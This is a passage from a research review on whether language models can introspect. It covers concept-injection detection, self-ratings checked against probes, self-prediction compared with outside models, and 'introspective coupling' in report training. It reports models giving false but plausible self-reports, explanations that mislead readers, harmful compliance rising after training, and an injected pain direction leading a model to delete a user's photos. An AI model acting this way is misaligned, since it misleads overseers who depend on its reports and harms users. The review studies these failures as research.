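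Detection also depended heavily on strength. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had predicted this with a formula from signal detection:

signal-to-noise ratio = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

where Σ describes how much the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. An injection stands out if it is strong, or if it points in a direction in which the activations seldom vary. Gemma detected 0% of injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Strength 1 has a natural meaning here because the researchers did not rescale their directions. It adds as much as the request "Tell me about London" itself contributes compared with requests about neutral objects. The main test averages over strengths from 1 to 8, so most of its injections were larger than that.

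The researchers then computed directions for the same concepts by other methods and rescaled them to the same size. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of injections when the new direction was close to the one used in training (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more, where 1 means the same direction), but at most 9% when the similarity was below 0.3. A model that had learned to notice anything odd would have detected more of the dissimilar directions, so Gemma had learned to recognize a family of directions, probably in part because it was trained to ignore random noise.

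The training had serious side effects. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Halving the adapter's strength raised the score to 78.1% but cut detection to 43%. Even with nothing injected, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before. Learning to detect injections also did not help the models resist them. Injections that pushed Gemma toward a particular wrong answer succeeded 39.6% of the time after training, compared with 14.1% before. One reason is that untrained models often produce gibberish under strong injections, while the trained ones stay fluent and give the wrong answer.

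### Asking where the injection is

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, object to asking small models the yes-or-no question of whether they detect an injection. Injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to answer "yes", but by the same amount as when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. The two effects had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength. An appendix draws the opposite conclusion from this correlation, apparently by mistake. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such bias, so the problem may be specific to smaller models.

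Hahami and colleagues therefore showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. A tendency to say "yes" doesn't help on this task, and guessing is right 10% of the time. They trained models with injections at randomly chosen layers, then tested them on 50 new concepts. Accuracy, averaged over layers and strengths, rose from 9.6% to 60.6% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The gains were smaller for the 3B model, from 14.4% to 34.7%, and for the 8B model, from 16.8% to 28.3%. The 1B model reached only 14.9% when trained on random noise instead of concepts. General ability declined much less than in Gemma, with the 1B model's MMLU score falling from 49.1% to 46.7%.

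The same paper reports that the skill carried over to a task the models had not practiced, judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The 1B model improved from 30.2% to 52.2%. The researchers run every comparison twice with the strengths swapped, so guessing would score 50%, and the trained model did little better than that on average. The untrained model usually picked the weaker injection, so reversing its answers would have been right about 70% of the time. The 52.2% comes from a version that also learned to name the concept, while the version that scored 60.6% at finding the sentence got only 47.8% on the comparison.

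The best results give better evidence of transfer. At its best combination of layer and strengths, the trained 1B model got every comparison right, whereas the untrained model never got more than 49.9% right. The trained model seems to have learned to compare injections under some conditions but still gets them wrong under others.

Finding the right sentence may also require less access to internal states than the method's name suggests. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that a model not trained on the ten-sentence task found the sentence up to 88% of the time when the injection was in an early layer, but did no better than chance when it was in a later one. Early layers are still close to the words of the prompt, so an injection there may act much like a strange word in the sentence, which the model could find by reading.

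### Pain that models represent but do not report

Pain is a harder test, since models have learned to deny having feelings. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other sensations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected this direction into three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, while they worked on neutral tasks. He then asked the models what had changed, with the options pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing. The experimenter knows which direction he added, though whether such a model suffers is a separate question.

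The injection also changes what the model writes, so a model could guess the right answer from its own text. Ferrara controlled for this by showing the model the same altered text with no injection. Under one wording at the highest strength, Llama 3.1 8B named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the injection and in 3 of those 120 from the text alone. The two smaller models never named pain under any other combination of wording and strength. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. In these tests, Ferrara stopped the injection before asking the question, but keeping it on made little difference. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, the models named pain at most 1.9% of the time.

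A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, told pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the model began its report, so the activations still contained the information. The injection also had a large effect on behavior, which an auditor relying on the model's reports would have missed. When Ferrara had Qwen2.5-32B choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain direction injected and in none without it.

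Ferrara then trained adapters to report the state, using examples whose text was the same regardless of what he had injected. The adapters were right on 100% of new tasks, even when he replaced the technical question with "how do you feel right now?" The untrained models' failure to report the state therefore doesn't mean that reporting it was impossible.

The adapters did much worse on new states. Ferrara trained one on pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and a random direction, then tested it on sadness, anger, calm, music and another random direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, it named the trained states every time and the new ones 0% to 6% of the time. It reported sadness as pain in every trial and anger as fear in 70%. These reports are false, but they are close enough to the truth to sound right, and a grader who knew only that the model was in some negative state might well accept them. (When he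 asked the question in everyday words, the adapter named anger correctly in 51% of trials, so it had picked up something about new states that its usual answers did not show.)

This looks inconsistent with the success of Fonseca Rivera and Africa on 121 unseen concepts. One likely reason for the difference is that they trained on a wider variety of concepts. An adapter trained on six labels is unlikely to use a seventh, whereas training on 500 concepts may teach a model to turn a direction into a word. Another likely reason is that their training and test directions were produced by the same method, and detection collapsed only with methods that produced very different directions.

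### Ratings of states that nobody injected

Researchers also ask models to rate their own states on a numeric scale. In *Don't Ask*, Nicolas Martorell and Bruno Bianchi compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight untrained models, over 100 ten-turn conversations per model. After each turn they asked, for example, how happy the model was from 0 to 9. As the rating they took the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

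rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9).

They read each probe twice, first over the model's last response before the question and then just as the model began its answer. A researcher would usually want the earlier reading. For wellbeing, interest and focus, the model's ratings rose on average over the conversation while probe scores from the earlier reading fell. Where ratings and probe scores did move together, the earlier reading explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for the later one.

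Asking a model to rate its state seems to change that state. The question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about how long the last response had been. The ratings carried some information about the state, because injecting a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But they were not specific to the state being rated, since in only 9 of the 32 was a rating more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states. Larger models did no better.

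The training label should come from activations before the question, because a model trained on later activations can learn to describe a state that the question produced. The researcher should also check that a model trained to report boredom doesn't give the same number for sadness. The probes are imperfect ground truth, because Martorell and Bianchi built them from responses the model gave when instructed to act happy or bored.

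### Does the model learn to read its states or to detect tampering?

The main objection to training on injections is that a model might learn to detect an artificial change to its internal state but still be unable to report its normal internal states. Lindsey acknowledges that no model encounters injections in ordinary use, and Hahami and colleagues leave open whether their training helps in natural settings. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald in which models could detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

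The simplest form of the objection doesn't fit the trained models. Gemma ignored most random noise, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models usually named the concept as well as detecting it. But a model could recognize and name 500 kinds of tampering without being able to read a state that arose without tampering.

Another of Lindsey's experiments provides some evidence that models consult their ordinary internal states even without being trained to report them. He forced a model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it called the answer an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, it more often claimed that the answer was intentional and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. So the model seems to check its earlier activations to decide whether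 a word was its own, even when nothing has been injected. This ability is narrow, and the experiment shows that it can be fooled.

Another of Lindsey's results could be used to separate the two explanations. When he told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, the direction for aquariums appeared in their activations, although he had not injected it. A researcher could train a model on injections, then have it copy the same sentence twice, once while thinking about aquariums and once while thinking about bread. After each run, the researcher would block the model's access to the instruction, keep the activations from the copied sentence, and ask which word it had been thinking about. The visible text would be the same in both runs, so only the activations could indicate the right word.

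The test would need an untrained copy of the model for comparison. It would also need runs with no instruction to think about anything, to count false alarms, and injections of the same two words at the strength they reach naturally. Without those injections, a failure might mean only that the natural state was too faint. If the trained model named the injected words at that strength but not the natural ones, it would have learned to detect tampering. If it named both, and its answer changed when the researcher swapped the stored activations between runs, it would be reading at least one kind of ordinary state.

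Gemma's results suggest that the strength of an injection could determine whether a model detects it. Gemma detected about half of the injections that were as strong as a direct request to talk about the concept, and none at half that strength. A model trained this way might report concepts it represents strongly and miss fainter ones, which could include the effect of a user's passing suggestion about carbon dioxide.

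## Testing whether a model knows more about itself than an outside model does

When a model's output states that a user's suggestion swayed its answer, the statement may draw on information inside the model, or it may be the conclusion any observer would reach. Researchers test this by asking a different model the same questions and comparing the answers. Psychologists first made this kind of comparison with people. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, participants read word lists that changed some of their later answers. Their guesses about which lists had done this closely matched the guesses of outsiders, but neither group's guesses matched the lists' actual effects.

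Results for language models are mixed. Binder and colleagues found that models had an advantage over outside models in reporting on themselves in tasks involving letters and words, but not in reporting the effect of hints. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in reporting the effects of edits to a prompt.

### How to run the comparison

The test uses two models, A and B, and a question with a known answer, such as whether removing the user's suggestion would change a model's reply.

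1. Record how A behaves on many prompts and keep part of the record for testing. Do the same for B.
2. Train a copy of A and a copy of B on A's record, with the same examples and the same amount of training. Then train fresh copies of both on B's record.
3. Give both models the same text and the same amount of computation when they answer. If A can write out its reasoning first, B should be able to as well.
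4. Ask a strong third model to answer from the transcript alone, without training it on A or B.
5. Calculate the score for always giving the most common answer.

Both directions matter because one model may be better at the task in general, or easier to predict. Let s(A, B) be A's score at predicting B. If each score is the sum of the predictor's general skill, the target's predictability and a bonus for predicting oneself, then

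self-advantage = [s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2.

The formula cancels out differences in how skilled the models are at predicting and how predictable they are. For Llama and GPT-4o in Binder and colleagues' study, it gives a self-prediction advantage of about 15 percentage points. The formula is unreliable when either model scores close to chance, because a model that hasn't learned the task can't show an advantage on it.

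### What each result would mean

If each model predicts its own behavior better than the other can, its reports draw on something the other model did not get from the same record. This is evidence of privileged access, at least relative to the outside model in the test, but it doesn't show that the model monitors itself. Two copies of a weather program will predict each other's forecasts better than a different program can, even though neither copy monitors itself.

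A tie at high accuracy means that the chatbot's reports are accurate but an outside model could have given them. The reports can still be useful, because someone talking to a chatbot can question it on the spot and probably has no outside model trained on its record. A developer who has both can compare their answers. If the outside model predicts that the suggestion mattered and the chatbot denies it, the developer knows to rerun that case. But a tie is no reason to believe the chatbot over the outside model when they disagree.

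A tie near the baseline is weak evidence either way. Both models may have lacked the information, the wording may have confused them, or the training may have been too short.

### Models that explain their own features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the test to a model's internals in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They started with features, which are directions in the activations that tend to be strong on one kind of text. For example, a good description of a direction that is strong on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would be "city names".

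The target was Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many such directions, supplied about 131,000 of these directions, or features, per layer. Their descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database. Each explainer received a feature's direction, inserted where a model normally receives a word, and learned to write the feature's description. The target stayed fixed throughout, so even the "self" explainer was a trained copy of it.

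Another model used each description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each word of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, multiplied by 100. Li and colleagues also tested the explainers on whole activations and on differences between two activations, neither of which had appeared in training.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
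|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The target explained its own features better than a related model with nearly nine times as many parameters did. It also beat the Neuronpedia descriptions, which scored 43.3 on the new features, because some of those descriptions are wrong. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier and separately trained model, explained the target's features just as well. This result therefore doesn't show that the target has privileged access, if that means access no other model has.

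The advantage seems to come from similarity to the target. The target can use its own activations directly, and apparently so can its close relatives. Qwen and the 70B model needed an extra layer to translate the activations, and had to learn that translation from the same examples that taught them to write descriptions. When Li and colleagues trained the 70B model's translation layer beforehand to match its activations to the target's, the model caught up on new features and narrowed the gap elsewhere.

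Results with less training data support the same conclusion. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached only 35% of its own. This is useful in practice because descriptions are expensive to produce, and a developer can reach most of the final score with a small set by training the model to describe its own features.

### Swapped activations and removed hints

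Li and colleagues ran two further tests, this time in both directions.

In the first test, a model completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace the model's activation at one word, over a block of layers, with the activation from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether "France" becomes "Italy". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and, if so, to what. In the second test, the researchers add a line such as "Hint: A" to an MMLU question, and the explainer has to predict what happens when they remove it. The table gives the share of predictions that were entirely correct.

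| Test | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Swapped activation | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% |

For swapped activations, the formula gives a self-advantage of 8.4 points, and each model predicts itself better than the other model does. It is less clear whether this advantage comes from reading the activation. When the researchers withheld the swapped-in activation, Qwen still predicted itself with 59.9% accuracy and Llama with 45.2%. Both scores are higher than the other model achieved when given the activation. Most of a model's accuracy probably comes from knowing how it would complete a sentence about Rome, much as in self-simulation.

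The hint results are harder to interpret. The formula gives 16.6 points, but this means little because Llama scored so low. Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. Llama's guesses about the new answer were no better than chance, and its score of 18.2% was below the 21.0% it got before training, when it mostly repeated the hint.

Li and colleagues still see evidence of privileged access, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. Qwen's result, though, could simply mean Qwen is easier to predict. Llama scored 3.6 points higher on itself than on Qwen, which counts against this, but Llama had barely learned the task. The researchers initially hypothesized that a model can explain itself more accurately than other models can explain it, and Llama is a counterexample on hints.

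This narrows the conflict with the results of Karvonen and colleagues, who studied the same two model families. On the yes-or-no question of whether removing the hint would change Llama's answer, Li and colleagues' two explainers also scored about the same (58.2 for Llama and 59.4 for Qwen, on a scale that weights "yes" and "no" cases equally). The results conflict mostly on Qwen, and Llama's weakness as an explainer could account for much of that conflict.

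### Explanations that help a reader predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that had no special training, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical case, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features. Five other models predict the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

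There were 7,000 such pairs, drawn from seven datasets on topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation eliminates 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%. The measured gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% between models, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It also varied by topic, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

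Some explanations did harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it, which happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. (The definition seems to require only that all five were wrong, so it may include cases they would have got wrong anyway.)

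To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each of a model's explanations with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more helpful than the replacements in every family.

| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
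| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

The model's own explanations have a consistent but small advantage over an outsider's. The outsider's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though the outsider knew only that it agreed with the model on one case. If predictors are wrong about 30% of the time without an explanation, as the study's figures suggest, the model's own explanation leads to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred than the outsider's.

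Part of the lead over an outside model may arise because a reasoning model can look back at its reasoning when it explains itself, and an outside model can't. The Gemma models, which don't write out such reasoning, had the smallest lead. Even that lead can be explained without the model inspecting its own verdicts. A model trained to associate age with heart disease will tend to use age in its verdicts and also to mention age when asked about heart disease, so its explanation will predict its verdicts.

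### Temperature and grammar

Some of the clearest null results come from questions about a model's own settings and knowledge of language. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether their temperature setting was high or low. They counted a correct answer as an example of introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated this experiment with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, regardless of the actual temperature. They were judging the style of the sentence, which any reader could do.

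Song and colleagues then had models judge the temperature used to generate sentences, both their own and other models'. A model was no better at judging its own temperature than another model was, and neither beat random guessing. This undermines the claim that these models can report their temperature, but it is only weak evidence about privileged access in general. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network never receives the setting as an input. A model could in principle notice that its sentence contains words to which it had given low probabilities, which would be harder for another model with different probabilities. These models showed no sign of noticing this.

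*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) uses a better-defined ground truth, the probabilities a model gives to sentences, which show directly what it has learned about grammar. The researchers asked 21 open models questions such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" and checked whether each model's replies matched its own probabilities. Because most models have learned similar grammar, the replies also had to predict those probabilities better than a second model with nearly identical knowledge could. The researchers conclude that the models fail to introspect.

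This outside model is much harder to beat than those in most other studies. It resembles Llama 3 8B in the feature experiment, where the target model also had no advantage.

### Knowing whether an answer will be right

A tie can also hide private information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations on the question, and others used a different model's. The three main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

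On the full test sets, a model's own activations generally predicted its success no better than another model's activations did. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so a probe that learned only whether Gemma would succeed could predict Llama's success quite well.

The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions than an outside model's for all three models on all three datasets. The advantage was modest, about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. It appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the private information concerns whether the model has recalled a fact. On math questions, there was still no advantage.

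This selection handicaps the outside probe, because anything it has learned about its own model's success now points to the wrong answer, so the size of the lead is hard to interpret. But the handicap exists only if a model's activations contain information specific to that model, and no such lead appeared in math. The result is therefore still decent evidence of private information about factual recall. However, it shows what a probe can read from the activations, which the model itself may be unable to put into words.

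### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from which outside model researchers choose. A model that only ties with a near-twin may still far outperform an unrelated model, because the near-twin shares most of its knowledge. Testing against only one outside model doesn't show how far the advantage extends. It would be better to use at least a close relative and a model from another family.

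It also matters how much of the target's behavior the outside model has seen. Binder and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of examples, while Mayne and colleagues' outside models had seen one answer. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report that models predict themselves better on average than their peers predict them, over tasks that include guessing the *k*-th word of a reply and recognizing which of five similar questions produced an answer. They did not train the peers on the target at all. Their result shows that a model has an advantage over peers without that training, but a peer might catch up after seeing enough examples.

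Whether a model has an advantage over an outside model in predicting itself probably depends most on the task. The advantage tends to appear when the answer depends on something arbitrary about the model, such as which country it would add to a list or whether it can recall a particular fact, and to vanish when models share the relevant pattern. For example, a hard math problem is hard for most models, and a hint probably sways most models on questions they are unsure about. Karvonen and colleagues' results fit this less well, since they studied odd behaviors with odd causes. They suggest that the outside models and the models themselves were both still learning general tendencies, which may explain the mismatch.

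Ashuach and colleagues' method could help settle whether a model knows more than an outside model does about how hints affect it. A researcher would score only the questions on which a hint sways one model but not the other. If the two models were still equally accurate on those questions, and well above chance, it would be much harder to argue that agreement between them had hidden a model's advantage in judging itself.

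### Rival definitions of introspection

Researchers also disagree about what a lead would have to show. The table compares the main definitions.

| Proposed by | What a report must be | Whom it must beat |
|---|---|---|
| Comşa and Shanahan | Accurate, and caused by the state it describes | Nobody |
| Naphade and colleagues | An accurate belief about the model's own behavior, useful for decisions | Nobody |
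| Lindsey | Accurate, grounded, internal, and based on registering the state as a state | Nobody, but reading one's own output doesn't count |
| Binder and colleagues | Correct | A stronger model with the same training data |
| Li and colleagues | An accurate explanation of internal computations | Other models trained to explain them |
| Song and colleagues | More reliable than an outsider's conclusion | Any outside method that needs no more computation |
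| Singh and colleagues | Based on privileged access and on a representation of the model's own states | Anyone who can see the input |

(Li and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis about privileged access and not a definition of introspection.)

Song and colleagues object to the least demanding definition of introspection with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, and their temperature caused the report. But few people would call this introspection, since anyone who could read the thermometer had the same information.

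Read strictly, Song and colleagues' definition would exclude a result they cite as evidence of privileged self-access, that of Binder and colleagues. Anyone can give Llama a prompt, let it respond, and read the second letter of its answer, probably with about as much computation as Llama needs to predict that letter. The definition works better for facts that an outsider could find only by using a lot of computation to examine the network.

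*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes privileged access differently, as access to internal variables that outsiders can't reliably recover by studying behavior alone. On that view, the important comparison is with a strong model that reads transcripts. A model would still count as having privileged access if a probe or a sibling model could recover the same information from its activations.

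Lindsey's criteria separate introspection from self-modeling, which is accurate general knowledge a model has about how it behaves. A model can accurately report that it is risk-seeking without checking anything at the time, as a person can report their blood type. The weights that models report in Plunkett and colleagues' study may be knowledge of this kind. An outside model may well fail to match the accuracy of such reports, so outperforming it doesn't establish introspection in Lindsey's sense.

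The comparison with outsiders is the most useful standard for deciding whether to ask the model or someone else. A developer who wants to know about a momentary state, such as the effect of the last message, also needs to check that the report depends on that state, as Lindsey requires.

### Does introspection need more than privileged access?

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. The model must represent something about its own representations, such as that one of them has been altered. Privileged access is not enough because every computation in a language model uses its activations, including those nobody calls introspection, such as labeling a film review as positive.

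They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, but it falls short because it doesn't monitor anything as a state of its own. They think self-simulation also falls short because it gives the model its answer without any representation of how the model reached it.

Experiments by Singh and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies don't even establish privileged access. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues computed labels for sentences from a model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and found that it could label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these did at least as well as the model. When they derived the labels from a direction in the model's activations that was unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's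 accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the most common label.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with the claim that models can control their activations. Models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from their activations. Unable to change the text, four models showed only small effects that were inconsistent between datasets.

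Singh and colleagues also extended Lindsey's injection experiment. In some trials they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which could tell injections from ordinary trials, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added "manipulated by the prompt" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. So the models may be detecting that something is unusual, rather than specifically that their activations were changed.

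The best reply is that a prompt about an obsession changes the activations too. A model that monitored its states perfectly might detect that the concept was unusually prominent in both kinds of trial but have no way to detect the cause. Singh and colleagues accept this in a footnote, and add that telling the two kinds of trial apart wouldn't prove monitoring either. Their experiment is good evidence against the claim that these models specifically detect injections, but weak evidence about whether they monitor their states.

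A defender could also ask why second-order computation should matter to anyone who just wants accurate reports. A smoke alarm is useful without representing itself as an alarm. Singh and colleagues partly concede this, since they target a strong notion of introspection that they don't attribute to the researchers they criticize. But a smoke alarm detects only smoke, and Ferrara's adapters seem similarly limited. They perfectly reported the states they were trained on but labeled sadness, a new state, as pain. A general ability to represent one's own states might handle new states better.

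Accuracy alone can't show whether a model has that ability. Singh and colleagues suggest looking inside the network for a reporting mechanism that is separate from the one that does the task. In the photosynthesis quiz, disabling that mechanism might stop the model from reporting the suggestion's influence without changing how the suggestion affects its answers.

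## Testing whether reports follow the model when its behavior changes

A developer normally collects the labels for report training before the training starts, but the training adjusts the same weights that produce the model's answers. In the photosynthesis quiz, a label might record that the user's suggestion changed the answer. If the trained chatbot now answers "water" with or without the suggestion, that label is out of date, and a chatbot that learned it perfectly would describe how it behaved before training.

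The drift can be large. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers to MMLU questions. When they did nothing to preserve its behavior, it gave the same pair of answers as before, one with the hint and one without, on only about 54% of questions. Almost all of the change was in the answers with the hint, so the training had changed the very effect the model was learning to explain.

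### Keeping the labels true

Li lists three obvious options: regenerate the labels constantly during training, regenerate them occasionally, or keep the old ones and hope the behavior doesn't shift too much. Regenerating them takes a lot of compute when each label requires many reruns.

A developer can also try to stop the behavior from changing. In a preliminary experiment, Karvonen and colleagues penalized departures from the original model's behavior on 1% of the training samples, and Qwen3-8B's behavior on ordinary prompts stayed essentially the same. They point out that a company could then add report training after all its other training, without altering the product or refreshing the labels. Any later update to the model would again change the behavior that the labels describe.

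*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses no fixed labels. The model states a rule about its behavior, such as which requests it refuses, and also responds to actual requests. A consistency function scores how well the rule predicts the responses, and training raises the average score. The rule and the responses both come from the current model, so the comparison stays up to date as the model changes. But the score rises just as much when the model changes its behavior to fit the rule as when it corrects the rule. That may be welcome if the rule describes better behavior, but a developer who only wanted an accurate description would have changed the model's behavior too.

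### What happens when the old labels are wrong

Guo and colleagues kept the old labels and checked which model the reports ended up describing. Their training minimizes

loss = average of −log P(correct explanation) + λ × average of KL(original answers ‖ current answers).

The first term falls as the model gives more probability to explanations that are true of the original model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the current model gives every answer the same probability as the original did, and grows as the two diverge. The number λ weights this second term and was 1 in the main experiments. The penalty reduced the drift without eliminating it, so the old and new models still behave differently on some questions, such as the one below.

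| | Answer with the hint | Answer without the hint | True report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | Removing the hint changes the answer to B |
| Trained model | B | B | Removing the hint leaves the answer at B |

The researchers scored the trained model in two ways on held-out questions. "Orig" is the share of its reports that exactly match what is true of the original model, and "Self" is the share that match what is true of the current model. In the example, reporting "changes to B" raises Orig, and reporting "stays at B" raises Self. All the training labels came from the original model, so one would expect Orig to be higher. Guo and colleagues call it introspective coupling when Self is higher.

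They found it on three tasks. The last column gives the share of reports that match the current model, counting only cases where accurate reports would differ before and after the change in behavior.

| Task | What the researchers remove | Fits the current model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | A suggested answer | 79% |
| Judging who was in the wrong in a personal dispute | A system prompt that presents the story as someone's Reddit post | 82% |
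| Refusing or complying with a request | A system prompt that describes the user's role | 63% |

On the MMLU task, Self was about 88% and Orig was 78.5%. A developer who checked the reports only against the original labels would have seen 78.5% and counted many true reports as errors.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the trained model's behavior had simply become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's behavior and on explanations that were true of that model. The copy explained the trained model with 78.5% accuracy, while the trained model explained itself with 88% accuracy without having seen those explanations. The copy is nearly identical to its target, and such models have been the hardest outside models to beat at explaining a model's behavior. The copy also repeated the original effect, explaining its own behavior better than the behavior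 it had learned to describe.

Self-simulation would produce this pattern. If each model works out how it would answer the question without the hint and reports that answer, it will still describe itself after training on another model's labels. Singh and colleagues accept that such a simulated answer can't be recovered from the prompt alone. Guo and colleagues claim only this kind of behavioral introspection and say they aren't attributing metacognitive awareness to the models.

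Training without the penalty is the most straightforward method, but it reversed the effect. The model's reports then fitted the original model better than the current one, as expected from the stale-label problem. A small penalty prevented this, with coupling appearing at every λ from about 0.005 upward.

### Moving the answer and the report together

If the model computes its report from its answer, an intervention that changes one should change the other. Guo and colleagues paired questions that contained the same hint, where removing the hint changed the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied activations from the first question into the second, one layer and one word position at a time, and measured

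effect = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score).

The scores are the raw values the network assigns to the relevant output. An effect of 0 means the copying changed nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the output for the question the activations came from. The effect was calculated once for the answer and once for the report.

Across positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without it. Some correlation is expected even without training, because the answer and the report depend on the same question, but in the untrained model it was only 0.20.

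The evidence is weaker for the other half of the report. To say what removing the hint would do, the model also needs its answer without the hint. Guo and colleagues measured the effect on that answer and found a meaningful correlation when copying from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't, but not in the opposite direction. This version of the test is noisier because the patched words differ between the two prompts, but the researchers have no explanation for the asymmetry.

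### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues hypothesize that the labels have to stay reasonably true of the model throughout training. They tested this by rewriting the labels at every step so that a chosen share was true of the current model and the rest were wrong at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were true, and both scores collapsed at 60% or less. In all of these runs, the model's behavior matched the original's only about half the time, so coupling did not require the model to stay close to the original. Most of the labels in the successful runs described the current model, so it is unsurprising that the reports did too. The more useful finding is that training still worked with up to 30% of the labels wrong.

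A more surprising result came from training Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behavior while the penalty limited changes to Qwen's own behavior. The two models' true explanations agreed on only 53% of questions. Qwen's reports still described its own current behavior better than Llama's or the original Qwen's, for every mixture of the two models' labels. The Self score fell from 88% with only Qwen's labels to 69% with only Llama's. A developer could therefore reuse another model's labels when new ones cost too much, but the reports would be considerably less accurate.

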